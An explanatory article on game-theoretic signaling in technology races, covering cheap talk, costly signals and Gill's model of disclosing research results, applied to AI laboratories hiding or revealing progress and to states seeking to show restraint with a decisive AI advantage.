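# When competitors in a technology race reveal, exaggerate or hide their progress

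## What can a racer do with what it alone knows about its progress?

In a technology race, companies or states compete to develop a technology first, and each racer knows more about its own progress than its rivals do. Suppose an AI laboratory has found a training method that its closest rival will need another six months to find. The laboratory can publish the method, announce a bigger result than it has, or keep quiet and build on the method in private. One of its researchers can also post online that something good is coming but give no details, which leaves the rival unsure what the laboratory has found.

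Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has faced roughly this decision. According to a Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the laboratory had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the stricter rules were meant to protect the company's edge. In 2017 Google researchers had published the Transformer, the neural-network design on which OpenAI later built its GPT models. Mora, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, describes the delay as a way to stop OpenAI and others from profiting from Google's research like that again. One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine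 us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

A racer's *private information* is what it knows about its own progress and its rivals don't. At an AI company this would include how unreleased models score on standard tests, how much computing power they use and how they relate to the models on sale. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that companies disclose this information so that outsiders can judge how fast internal progress is, which they mostly can't do now. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more capable than the public ones, though it is hard to tell from outside by how much. The article summarises a report by Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources.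 *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this gap in a model of two racing firms, where each firm sees the other's internal capability only after a fixed lag, once the other has deployed it.

A racer has to guess at its rival's results too, so the laboratory's six months are an estimate. The rival may already have the same method and be keeping it secret. Secrets also leak. In March 2026 Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone through a wrong setting in its publishing software, including a draft announcement of a finished model, Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the company then confirmed it was testing a model it considered "a step change", well before it had meant to say so.

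While its progress is secret, the racer has four choices. It can *reveal* its progress accurately. It can *exaggerate* with a *bluff*, a claim or display meant to make its progress look greater than it is. It can *hide* its progress, either by staying silent or through *feigned weakness*, acting as if it has made less progress than it has. Or it can stay *ambiguous*, deliberately leaving rivals unsure whether it has a capability.

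Racers' conduct doesn't always fit neatly into revealing, exaggerating or hiding. After an unreleased OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek promised a "much better version" in the coming months. When a critic asked whether it would replace the company's main model or serve as a specialist, Tworek answered indirectly that OpenAI had never released a narrowly focused model, as The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model* reports. Rivals learned that a better model was coming, but not how good it was. Exaggeration is also hard to tell from honest optimism. Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to ship it the next month, then missed the June target and another date in mid-July, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders could not have known in May whether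 Google believed it would meet the June date.

### Who receives the message

In game theory, a *receiver* is anyone who gets a message and acts on it, and rivals are only one kind. Customers decide whether to buy now or wait. Investors decide where to put their money, governments what to fund or forbid, and allies whether to rely on a racer or make other arrangements. A racer can seldom speak to just one of them. The Mythos leak concerned a model that hardly anyone could use, yet on March 27, 2026, an exchange-traded fund of cybersecurity companies fell 4.5% and shares in Tenable, a security firm, fell 9%, according to CNBC figures cited in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude Mythos’*.

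Governments also pay attention to what companies say about their progress. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military researchers who treated AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that outplayed the best humans at the board game Go, as a measure of American state power, even though a private firm had built it. This makes it harder for a company to decide what to say. A laboratory that is raising money would like investors to think it is six months ahead, but it may prefer that its rival, or a foreign defence ministry, not think so.

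### Three kinds of message

How much a receiver should believe a message depends a good deal on what kind of message it is. *Cheap talk* is a claim, such as "We are six months ahead," that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check when the speaker makes it. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the example of a telephone message from an old friend, who can leave it with almost no effort and isn't forced to tell the truth.

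A *costly signal* is an action that a strong or sincere racer can take but that would do too much harm to a weak or insincere one. For example, the maker of a reliable washing machine can promise ten years of free repairs at little expense, but the same promise would ruin the maker of an unreliable one. If the difference in cost is large enough, a buyer can learn something about the machine from the promise without inspecting the motor.

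*Verifiable disclosure* is the sharing of information in a form that the receiver can check, so the sender can withhold it but can't falsify it. In Sobel's example, a pianist with a piano in the room can play to prove that she is at least as good as she claims. She can't prove that she is no better, since she might be playing badly on purpose. Similarly, a laboratory can demonstrate that a model solves a problem, but it will struggle to show that it isn't withholding a stronger one.

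AI companies have begun to produce some results that outsiders can check without seeing the model. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (November 2026) reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, with help from an unreleased research version of Claude. The communities around Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, said they had formally verified it. Such a check settles whether the proof is right, but readers still have to take somebody's word for how much of the work the model did.

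### How a message moves a belief

Game theorists usually represent a player's private information as its *type*, an approach John Harsanyi introduced in the late 1960s. In the simplest case, a racer is either strong, meaning it is ahead, or weak, meaning it is not. Its rival doesn't know which, but starts with some belief and revises that belief when a message arrives.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the laboratory is ahead. It also thinks that laboratories announce a breakthrough 90% of the time when they are ahead and 30% of the time when they are not. Out of 100 such laboratories, 40 would be ahead, and 36 of those would make the announcement. Of the 60 that are not ahead, 18 would also make it. Since 36 of the 54 announcements would come from laboratories that are ahead, an announcement should raise the rival's belief from 40% to about 67%.

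Now let the weak laboratories announce 90% of the time too. There are 36 announcements from the strong and 54 from the weak, and 36/90 is 40%. The rival is exactly where it started. In general, if *p* is the starting belief, *s* the rate at which strong racers send the message and *w* the rate at which weak ones do, Bayes' rule gives

belief after the message = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

When *s* equals *w*, the two rates cancel and only *p* is left, whether both rates are 90% or 5%. Only the ratio of *s* to *w* matters, so a rare claim that strong racers make three times as often as weak ones is as informative as a common claim with the same ratio.

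In the same example, bluffs by weak laboratories make the truthful announcements of strong ones less credible. If no weak laboratory ever made the announcement, a rival who heard it would be 100% sure that the laboratory was strong. Because 18 weak laboratories also make it, the rival's belief is only 67%, even when the announcement comes from one of the 36 strong laboratories telling the truth. Racers also cannot fool a well-informed rival on average. Only 4 of the 46 laboratories that stay silent are strong, so silence lowers the rival's belief to about 9%, and the average over all 100 cases is still 40%.

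But the rival has to know how often strong and weak laboratories make such announcements, and in a real race it can estimate this only from a handful of past cases, when the incentives may have been different. If it underestimates how often weak laboratories announce, it will find bluffs too convincing. For example, if it puts that rate at 30% when the true figure is 60%, it will be 67% sure that the laboratory is strong when the announcement justifies only 50%.

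### Separating and pooling

Racers choose what to announce based on how they expect the rival to react, and the rival reacts based on how it expects racers to choose. The rates result from these choices. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no racer gains by changing its own strategy alone. In Sobel's model, each type sends only the messages that benefit it most, the receiver acts in its own interest given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. In a *separating* equilibrium, strong and weak types send different messages, so the receiver learns which is which. In a *pooling* equilibrium, they all send the same message and the receiver learns nothing from it. An equilibrium with rates of 90% and 30% would fall between these two cases.

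*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows how small a change can turn one into the other. A company called Rayco wants to hire Sally. Only she knows whether her ability is high or low, and the two are equally likely. Rayco gains 1 if a high-ability Sally gets the demanding job, 3 if a low-ability Sally gets the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. In the first version, Sally also gains nothing from a mismatch, so she has no reason to lie. She states her ability, Rayco believes her, and cheap talk alone separates the types.

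The second version changes a single number. The demanding job now pays better, so a low-ability Sally gets 2 from it and 1 from the undemanding job. Whatever her ability, she wants Rayco to think it is high, so Rayco learns nothing from what she says and keeps its 50–50 belief. It offers her the undemanding job, which gives it 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. A high-ability Sally then gets zero, even though she told the truth. Most boasting in a technology race is more like the second version than the first, since a laboratory seeking investors wants to seem ahead whether or not it is.

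Talk can still be informative when the speaker has only a limited wish to exaggerate. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that the speaker then in effect names a range containing the truth rather than an exact value. A state that wants its rivals wary, but not alarmed enough to start a crash programme, might be in this position, and a vague "we are well advanced" could be more believable than a precise date. However, Farrell and Rabin point out that there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores all cheap talk, even when nobody has a reason to lie. They call this equilibrium "absurd" in the first Sally example, because people who share a language start from what words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want those words believed.

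### What the rival does next

Changing a rival's belief helps a racer only if it changes what the rival does. With the payoffs above, Rayco should offer Sally the demanding job only if it is more than 75% sure of her ability, so a message that raised its confidence from 50% to 70% would not get her the job. A racer therefore needs some idea of how far its rival's belief must move before the rival acts differently, and of what the rival would then do.

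When a racer reveals its progress, its rival may quit, carry on as before, or speed up. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists driving out competitors among the known motives for disclosure, along with showing strength and putting an idea on record as a defensive measure. But disclosure can also spur rivals on. Fortune recounts that OpenAI declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its competitors in late 2025. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes the same pressure among states, where one country's demonstration of a new military capability pushes its rivals to match it.

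If the message contains usable knowledge, the rival can copy it. Economists call the help that a disclosure gives to a rival's own research a *spillover*, and the Transformer is a very large example. A rival state might also respond with sabotage or an outright attack. Patell and Guest worry that governments might take extreme preventive action if they believed that American AI threatened their survival. They stress that this belief could be enough, even if the feared advantage were technically impossible. A boast to investors could therefore help provoke such action without the speaker having considered the risk.

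Or the rival may want to negotiate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow development of its most capable systems. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have.

The laboratory with the six-month lead therefore has to guess how a rival will respond before deciding what to say. A rival that is short of money may read the paper and drop out, but one with plenty of money and good engineers may have the method running within weeks, and the laboratory would lose most of its lead.

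## What makes a claim of progress believable?

A laboratory's lead can make a rival quit only if the rival believes the lead is real. Simply claiming a lead will seldom convince the rival, so the laboratory needs to do something that would be too difficult or expensive for a laboratory without the lead.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when a signal is believable, using job applicants as an example. Employers can't see how productive an applicant is. In the model, education doesn't make anyone more productive, but less productive people find it harder to complete. If the difference is large enough, only productive people get the degree, so employers can rely on it as a sign of productivity.

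The same condition applies to a racer's display of progress. Let *B* be what a racer gains if its rival believes it is strong. The display separates strong racers from weak ones when

cost to a strong racer < *B* < cost to a weak racer

Suppose that deterring the rival is worth 10. A strong racer would give up 4 to stage a public demonstration, mostly in staff time and computing power. A weak racer would have to fake part of it and would give up 12, including the risk of exposure. The strong racer would gain 6 overall and the weak one would lose 2, so only the strong racer demonstrates its progress, and the rival can believe the demonstration.

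Now suppose that faking gets easier and the weak racer's cost falls to 8. It would gain 2 by demonstrating, so observers could no longer use the demonstration to tell the two racers apart. The strong racer may be able to fix this with a bigger demonstration. If one that is 50% larger costs each racer 50% more, the cost is 6 for the strong racer and 12 for the weak one, and only the strong racer finds it worthwhile. But the strong racer's gain has dropped from 6 to 4, even though nobody is bluffing.

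If no bigger display is available, some weak racers may bluff while others don't. Say the rival starts out 40% sure that the racer is strong and will quit only if it is at least two-thirds sure. If every weak racer demonstrated, the rival would stay at 40% and carry on, so the weak racers would bear the cost of 8 and gain nothing. Suppose instead that, out of 100 racers, all 40 strong ones and 20 of the 60 weak ones demonstrate. A rival that sees a demonstration is then two-thirds sure that the racer is strong, so it is indifferent between quitting and carrying on. If it quits 80% of the time, a weak racer expects to gain 8 from demonstrating, which just covers the cost. This is an equilibrium in which a third of the demonstrations are bluffs.

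All of this concerns *capability*, meaning how far a racer has got. A racer's *intentions* are also private, such as whether a company will keep a safety promise or whether a state would use its lead to attack. Being ahead makes it easier to demonstrate a strong model, but being well-meaning doesn't, so a reckless laboratory can give the same demonstration as easily as a careful one with the same model. A signal of intention therefore usually has to involve a loss that depends on what the sender does later.

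### How much can talk convey?

A racer that wants to exaggerate only a little can still convey a rough range through cheap talk, and a simple version of Crawford and Sobel's model shows how rough the range has to be. Suppose a racer's progress is scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the racer wants its rival to overestimate it by exactly 10 points. It can't credibly name an exact score, because if the rival believed such claims, the racer would add 10. But it can credibly say whether its score is below or above 30. The rival would then guess 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A racer at exactly 30 would like the rival to guess 40, which is halfway between the two guesses, so it doesn't mind which it says. Racers below 30 do better with a guess of 15 and racers above 30 do better with 65, so they all tell the truth.

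In this version the dividing line is at 50 − 2*b*, where *b* is the number of points by which the racer wants to be overestimated. When *b* reaches 25, the line reaches zero and talk conveys nothing. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that messages became less informative as preferences diverged, as the model predicts.

A racer that wants its rival to give up has no such limit on how much it would exaggerate, so the rival learns nothing from its claims, as in the second Sally example. The same is true when anything good for one racer is bad for the other, because a message that helped the listener decide better would hurt the speaker, who would send a different one.

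### Sinking costs and tying hands

Political scientists adapted Spence's idea to threats between states, where the private information is usually whether a government really intends to fight. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a threat believable. A leader can *sink costs* by paying up front for a step such as mobilising troops, or *tie hands* by making a public commitment that brings punishment at home only if the leader backs down. Political scientists call this punishment an *audience cost*.

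In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that the logic ruling out bluffing doesn't seem to hold in every real case. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) offers a partial answer. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also raises the chance of winning a war, and bluffing is possible in a model that includes both effects.

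*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in two ways. A sunk cost comes now, whatever the sender does next, while an audience cost comes later and depends on what the sender does. That leaves two combinations Fearon hadn't covered. *Instalment costs* come later but fall due whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. *Reducible costs* come now, but the sender can recover some or all of them by following through. A government that builds bomb shelters pays immediately, and the shelters reduce its losses if it goes to war.

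Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The examples in this table come from CSET.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Large investments in facilities for testing AI systems |
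| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender can offset the cost over time | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

All of these mainly signal intention. A testing facility can show that a company takes testing seriously, but it is weak evidence of how good the company's models are. Quek points out that real actions rarely fit in one row. A testing facility has running costs, for instance, and a company that opens one with a press conference also puts some of its reputation at stake.

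Dewey Murdick, then director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Axios (2023) that a company's "Trust me" is a problem if it costs the company nothing. In a report, CSET looked at two cases in which AI companies had done more than ask for trust. OpenAI had published a system card with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and safety testing. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product. CSET counted the delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue for as long as it waited.

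The delay was probably a better signal of intention than the system card, but its cost depended on how good Claude was. A company loses a lot of money by holding back a strong chatbot but almost nothing by holding back one that barely works. As a signal of capability, the delay reverses Spence's condition, because the weaker racer loses less by waiting. An outsider who couldn't test Claude would have had trouble telling whether Anthropic was showing restraint or Claude wasn't ready. Anthropic could also end the delay whenever it liked. Quek treats costs that a sender pays in instalments and can stop paying as a separate case, because they may need something else, such as a public pledge, to be believable.

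In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release the model to the public. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, the company had concluded that the model's cybersecurity skills made a broad release irresponsible, so it gave access to selected technology partners instead. Because those partners could try the model, it is harder to dismiss the decision as cover for a weak product. In the same announcement, Anthropic also told customers and investors how capable the model was.

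### Do people believe costly signals?

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over a piece of territory, and that the threat's cost to X was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, a cost of 10 made the threat more believable than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at 2 as well.

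If rivals react as the respondents did, a company that gives up a little revenue or makes a small donation to safety research may gain no credibility. But the respondents had nothing at stake in the imaginary dispute they were judging, and they were told exactly what each signal had cost. A rival in a real race would also have to estimate that cost.

Other evidence is less favourable to costly signals. In an earlier experiment of Quek's, participants played the game against each other. Senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers were just as likely to give way when they saw no such signal. Quek also cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs had played a crucial role in any of them. Public pledges in AI may have similar problems. Google's promise to ship Gemini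 3.5 Pro in June 2026 tied its hands a little, because missing the date would be embarrassing, but Google missed it anyway.

### Can a state show that it would not abuse a decisive lead?

Patell and Guest apply the four mechanisms to an extreme case of making intentions believable. Suppose the United States is about to build AI so powerful that it would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way against any other state indefinitely. To avoid a preventive attack, it would want to show in advance that it would respect its rivals' sovereignty.

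Their game has two players, State A, which is about to gain the advantage, and its rival, State B. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A chooses how large a signal to send, and B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If B doesn't attack, A gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. B already knows that A will have the capability and is unsure only about A's intentions, so a demonstration of the capability would be no use.

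For example, suppose each side would lose 5 in a war. If A exploits its advantage, B loses 20, while an aggressive A gains 30 and a restrained A gains nothing. If A leaves B alone, both get zero.

Sunk costs can't show B that A is restrained. A restrained A would accept a cost of up to 5 to be believed, since that is what a war would cost it. An aggressive A would accept up to 35, because being believed saves it the war and lets it take the 30 afterwards. Any cost that a restrained A would accept, an aggressive A would accept too. In Spence's example the weak racer faced a higher cost for the same benefit, but here the aggressive state faces the same cost for a much larger benefit. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, because A owes them however it behaves.

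A can keep the peace by tying its hands, which means accepting a penalty that applies only if it exploits its advantage over B. With a penalty of 20, an aggressive A would still gain 10 by exploiting its advantage. With a penalty of 30 or more, it would leave B alone, so B has no reason to attack. Restrained and aggressive states both accept this penalty, so B doesn't learn which type it faces. Patell and Guest found an equilibrium that separates the two types only after adding the assumption that an aggressive A would rather fight a war now than leave its advantage unused. The penalty then has to be at least 35, and the aggressive state refuses it, so war follows.

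It's hard to think of a real penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries would have little power to punish a state that could already dominate them. For this reason, Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising, though still speculative. A would hand over something valuable as a deposit and lose it only if it broke its promise. In the model, this also works once the deposit reaches 30. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. But if powerful AI made the United States far richer, it might not mind losing the chips, or might be able to take them back by force.

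Intentions can also change after the signal, for instance when a new government takes office. If a restrained A will turn aggressive and exploit its advantage with probability *p*, B expects to lose 20*p* by waiting and 5 by fighting, so it stays at peace only if *p* is at most 25%. Such a change is a problem for tied hands, as Patell and Guest say, but only if the penalty is too small. In their model, a penalty of 30 would stop a newly aggressive government just as it would stop one that had always been aggressive. The bigger danger is probably that the new government would value exploiting its advantage at more than 30.

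A can reassure B more easily when B isn't sure that A will get the advantage. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A will get it and a 60% chance that A would then exploit it. B then has a 30% chance of losing 20, an expected loss of 6, which is more than the 5 it would lose in a war. If B put the chance of exploitation at 45% instead, its expected loss would be 4.5 and it would not go to war. Weak evidence, such as years of consistent diplomacy or the appointment of officials known for restraint, might lower B's estimate that much, though it would be nowhere near enough in the original game.

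Because B's fear depends on both capability and intention, a signal about one can change B's beliefs about the other. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon could tighten oversight of secret programmes for AI-derived weapons as a sign of restraint. They also warn that rivals could take the change as evidence that such weapons are on the way, which might speed up the race or even help provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

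### Does spending on computing prove progress?

AI companies also spend heavily on chips and data centres, but this is weak evidence that they have made progress. To be believable, a signal must cost more for a racer that isn't ahead, and a data centre costs about the same whether or not the company is ahead. Patell and Guest point out that the time researchers spend making models follow their instructions is little evidence of a state's restraint, since developers want such models anyway. Similarly, a company would buy most of its chips even if no rival were watching.

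A company's spending shows something about what it expects. Suppose a data centre costs 10 and will earn 15 if the company's next models succeed, and nothing if they don't. The company should build it only if it thinks the chance of success is more than two-thirds. A company that has privately found a better training method might put the chance at 80%, but so might one that is merely optimistic. Both would build, so their rivals could conclude that both were confident, but not that either had found a better method.

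The purchase is even weaker evidence if the company can limit its losses. If it could sell the data centre for 4 after a failure, it should build whenever the chance of success is above about 55%. If investors carry most of the risk, the managers may not need to be confident at all. A company that has fallen behind may also spend more than the leader to try to catch up.

A rival cannot work out how good a model is from what its developer spent. CSET's *Scaling AI* notes that inventive developers can sometimes make smaller models that match or outperform larger ones. A laboratory with a modest budget could therefore be ahead, and a rival that watched only construction sites would miss it.

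Spending is better evidence that a company intends to stay in the race than of how far it has progressed. Quek observes that paying part of the cost of a war in advance makes a threat to fight more believable, because the rest of the war is then cheaper. Similarly, a company that has already built its data centre can train its next model for less than one that still has to build it. A rival that hoped to wait until the company ran out of money or lost interest would have reason to reconsider, even if it could learn nothing about the company's current models from the data centre.

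## When does showing progress make a rival give up?

A rival that could make money only as the sole winner may quit if the leader reveals progress and the rival believes the leader will stay in the race. But the disclosure may also contain something the rival can use to compete. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004 working paper; journal version 2008) works out when disclosure is worth that risk.

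### Gill's model

Two firms are developing similar products in two stages, research and then development. Research gives each firm an intermediate result scored from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. Development costs each firm the same amount, *c*. The leader has finished its research, and only it knows its score. It decides whether to pay for development and whether to disclose its result. The follower sees any disclosure but can't see whether the leader chose to develop. It then finishes its own research and decides whether to develop.

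A firm that pays for development always gets a product, worth somewhere between its score and 1. On average, a firm with score *x* gets a product worth (1 + *x*)/2. It keeps all of that if its rival has dropped out, but only a share *α* if both firms finish, so a low *α* means fierce competition. A follower that knows the leader is going on should therefore continue only if its own score is at least

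2*c*/*α* − 1

Disclosure also helps the follower catch up. If the leader's score is x_a and the follower's is x_b, disclosure changes the follower's score to

max{x_b, x_b + *s*(x_a − x_b)}

where *s* is the spillover, between 0 and 1. With a spillover of 0.5, a follower that is behind closes half the gap. One that is already ahead learns nothing useful.

The follower can check the disclosed result and can also infer that the leader is continuing its project. A leader about to abandon its project would gain nothing by scaring off the follower, so it wouldn't pay even a small fee to disclose, such as the $120 a page that companies could pay to put findings in the publication *Research Disclosure*.

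Gill suggests that Boeing may have used disclosure this way. In January 2003, five years before its new airliner was due to enter service, Boeing named it the 7E7 and said the name signalled its commitment to developing the plane. This gave competitors little to copy. In June Boeing added that most of the plane's primary structure would be made of composite materials, which showed competitors which materials its engineers had chosen.

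### Why a leader might hide its best results

To compare the two effects, suppose that *c* is 0.4, *α* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.5 (these numbers are illustrative, not Gill's). The follower's threshold is then 0.8/0.6 − 1, or one-third.

If the leader discloses a score of 0.4, a follower with 0.2 rises to 0.3 and drops out, but one with 0.3 rises to 0.35 and continues. Followers who start below about 0.27 drop out, which is 27% of possible followers. Disclosing a score of 0.6 drives out only about 7%, because it raises weak followers' scores more. Disclosing a score above two-thirds drives out nobody, since even a follower starting at zero would end up above the threshold for continuing.

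The leader has to compare these figures with what it would expect from saying nothing. In this example's equilibrium, silence keeps out about 22% of followers, because they suspect that the leader is continuing development in secret. After paying for development, a leader with a score of 0.4 expects a profit of about 0.095 if it discloses and 0.081 if it stays silent. A leader with a score of 0.6 expects 0.101 if it discloses and 0.150 if it stays silent. The two options are equally good at a score of about 0.45, and above that the leader keeps its result secret.

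Leaders with scores below 0.09 abandon the project. Those between 0.09 and 0.16 continue only because they can disclose their progress. A leader with a score of 0.12, for example, would expect to lose money if it had to stay silent, but by disclosing it can drive out a third of followers and make a small profit.

If the spillover is only 0.2, disclosing even a nearly perfect result drives out 17% of followers. The leader then discloses every result that is good enough to continue with, including the best. Silence no longer deters anyone, because only leaders that have given up stay silent.

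In Gill's model, a better result deters fewer rivals, partly because the profit a follower loses when the leader finishes doesn't depend on how good the leader's product is. Gill says it would be more realistic for the loss to depend on how close the two products are, but that this would make the model too hard to solve. With that change, a strong result might deter more rivals, but any follower that stayed in would also be a more dangerous competitor after learning from it.

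Gill also assumes that the leader must disclose either its exact score or nothing. Real firms can often show part of their work, just as Sobel's pianist could play below her best. In the worked example, if a leader with a score of 0.8 could choose to show only a piece of work worth 0.3, it would drive out a third of followers, because none of the weak ones could catch up enough to continue. The prediction that leaders hide their best results is therefore strongest when they can't prove their progress without giving most of it away.

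### How cost and competition change the decision

Gill finds four patterns, depending on the cost of development and how much competition reduces profits. The figures in this table are also worked examples, with a spillover of 0.5.

| Cost and competition | Example | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost, competition not too strong | *c* = 0.2, *α* = 0.6 | Always continues, in secret | Always continues |
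| Medium cost, weak competition | *c* = 0.4, *α* = 0.6 | Quits below 0.09, discloses up to 0.45, keeps better results secret | Drops out 22–33% of the time after a disclosure and 22% after silence |
| Medium cost, strong competition | *c* = 0.4, *α* = 0.5 | Always continues, in secret | Drops out 60% of the time |
| High cost | *c* = 0.7, *α* = 0.6 | Quits below 0.4, discloses everything better | Always drops out after a disclosure |

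When development is cheap, the follower will continue whatever the leader reveals, so disclosure can only help the follower. When development is very expensive, the follower can't profit alongside the leader even with a perfect result, so the leader can disclose without worrying about what the follower might learn.

With medium costs and strong competition, silence deters the follower just as effectively as disclosure would. Because 60% of followers will stay out if the leader continues, even a leader with a score of zero can expect to break even. The follower can work this out, so it assumes that a silent leader is continuing. It would learn nothing new about the leader's plans from disclosure, which might also help it catch up. Gill finds other equilibria in which the leader always discloses, but he considers them unconvincing because they require the follower to take an unexpected silence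 as a sign that the leader has probably quit.

Silence can also make a follower drop out when costs are high, if competition is strong enough. Suppose *c* is 0.7 and *α* is 0.4, and leaders never disclose. A follower that hears nothing thinks there is a 60% chance that the leader is going on. Even a product worth the maximum of 1 would then earn only 0.64 on average, less than the 0.7 it costs, so every follower drops out. But the same numbers also allow another equilibrium, in which leaders always disclose when they go on, and a follower that hears nothing concludes that the leader has quit. Whether a leader can rely on silence therefore depends on what rivals expect leaders to do.

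### When the news makes a rival work harder

A rival may react to how far behind it is, not only to whether the leader will finish. Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, argue that firms often do research in such secrecy that a follower doesn't know its position, and that learning it can make the follower quit or put in less effort. But a rival that learns it is level with the leader may invest more. In a 2004 model by Gordon, which Gill summarises, firms may prefer not to disclose results for this reason, even though they can do so without any spillover.

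In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek (2021) models firms that can adjust their effort continuously. Each firm needs two breakthroughs to win a patent, and it can prove that it has made the first without revealing the technology behind it. Kocourek compares this to Samsung's video of a working folding phone and to SpaceX's rocket launches.

Kocourek first solves a version in which both firms can see each other's progress. He measures the difficulty of the research by multiplying the cost of effort by the rate at which firms discount future rewards, then dividing by the value of the patent. At a difficulty of 0.1, his equations imply that a firm with no breakthrough puts in about 29% less effort if its rival has one, while a firm with a breakthrough puts in about 48% more effort if its rival has one too.

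When progress is private, a firm has to guess how its rival will react if it reveals a breakthrough. Revealing also gives up an advantage, since the rival then knows where the firm stands and will never reveal its own breakthrough in return. In Kocourek's numerical results, firms reveal at once if the difficulty is above about 0.17, because the rival will probably be stuck for a long time. Below about 0.11 they never reveal, because the rival is likely to catch up soon. Between those values, each firm would like to discourage the other but would rather the other revealed first, so they reveal only some of the time.

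A rival may also give up because it thinks the problem has no solution. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, neither firm knows whether the first stage is possible. Suppose both start out 50% sure that it is, and that if it is, each had an even chance of solving it by now. If both would have announced a success but neither has, their confidence falls to 20%. Firms in this model disclose early successes to collect the reward for the first stage, but hide later ones in the hope that the rival is about to quit, since an announcement would show the rival that its research could work.

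### Publishing to block a patent, or to help a rival

Patent law gives firms another reason to publish. A patent office compares an application with the *prior art*, roughly everything the public already knows, and rejects it if the advance is too small. Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, argued that a firm about to lose a patent race can publish its findings so that the winner gets a narrower patent or none. The loser can then keep using its own research. This tactic is usually called *defensive publication*.

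Lichtman and colleagues doubted that publishing would often work for firms that were behind. American law then favoured the first person to conceive of an invention, even if someone else applied for the patent first, so a follower's article seldom hurt a leader that had already had the idea. In most of the remaining cases, the follower still had a fair chance of winning, and its article might prevent it from getting a patent itself. This objection is weaker now because, since 2013, the United States has given priority to the first inventor to file.

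A follower might do better by threatening to publish unless the leader grants it a cheap licence. Parchomovsky thought that leaders would refuse, because paying one firm would attract false threats from others. Lichtman and colleagues replied that a follower can show the leader its article to prove its threat is real. It loses nothing by trying, because it can still publish if the talks fail.

They also found that a leader may gain by publishing even if this lowers the value of its own patent. Suppose a patent is worth 100, finishing the race costs each firm 30, and the leader has a 60% chance of winning. The follower expects to gain 10, so it stays. If the leader publishes enough to cut the patent's value to 70, the follower expects to lose 2, so it quits. The leader's expected gain rises from 30 to 40 because it is now certain to win, even though the patent is worth less.

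Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, describe a firm that publishes findings but still intends to patent. Publication raises the standard that any later invention has to meet, so the race lasts longer. This could save a firm whose rival was about to finish, but it wouldn't make the rival quit. Some of IBM's behaviour fits this account. Gill cites Baker and Mezzetti's calculation that one in six of the patents IBM received from 1996 to 2001 cited findings IBM had already published in its own technical bulletin.

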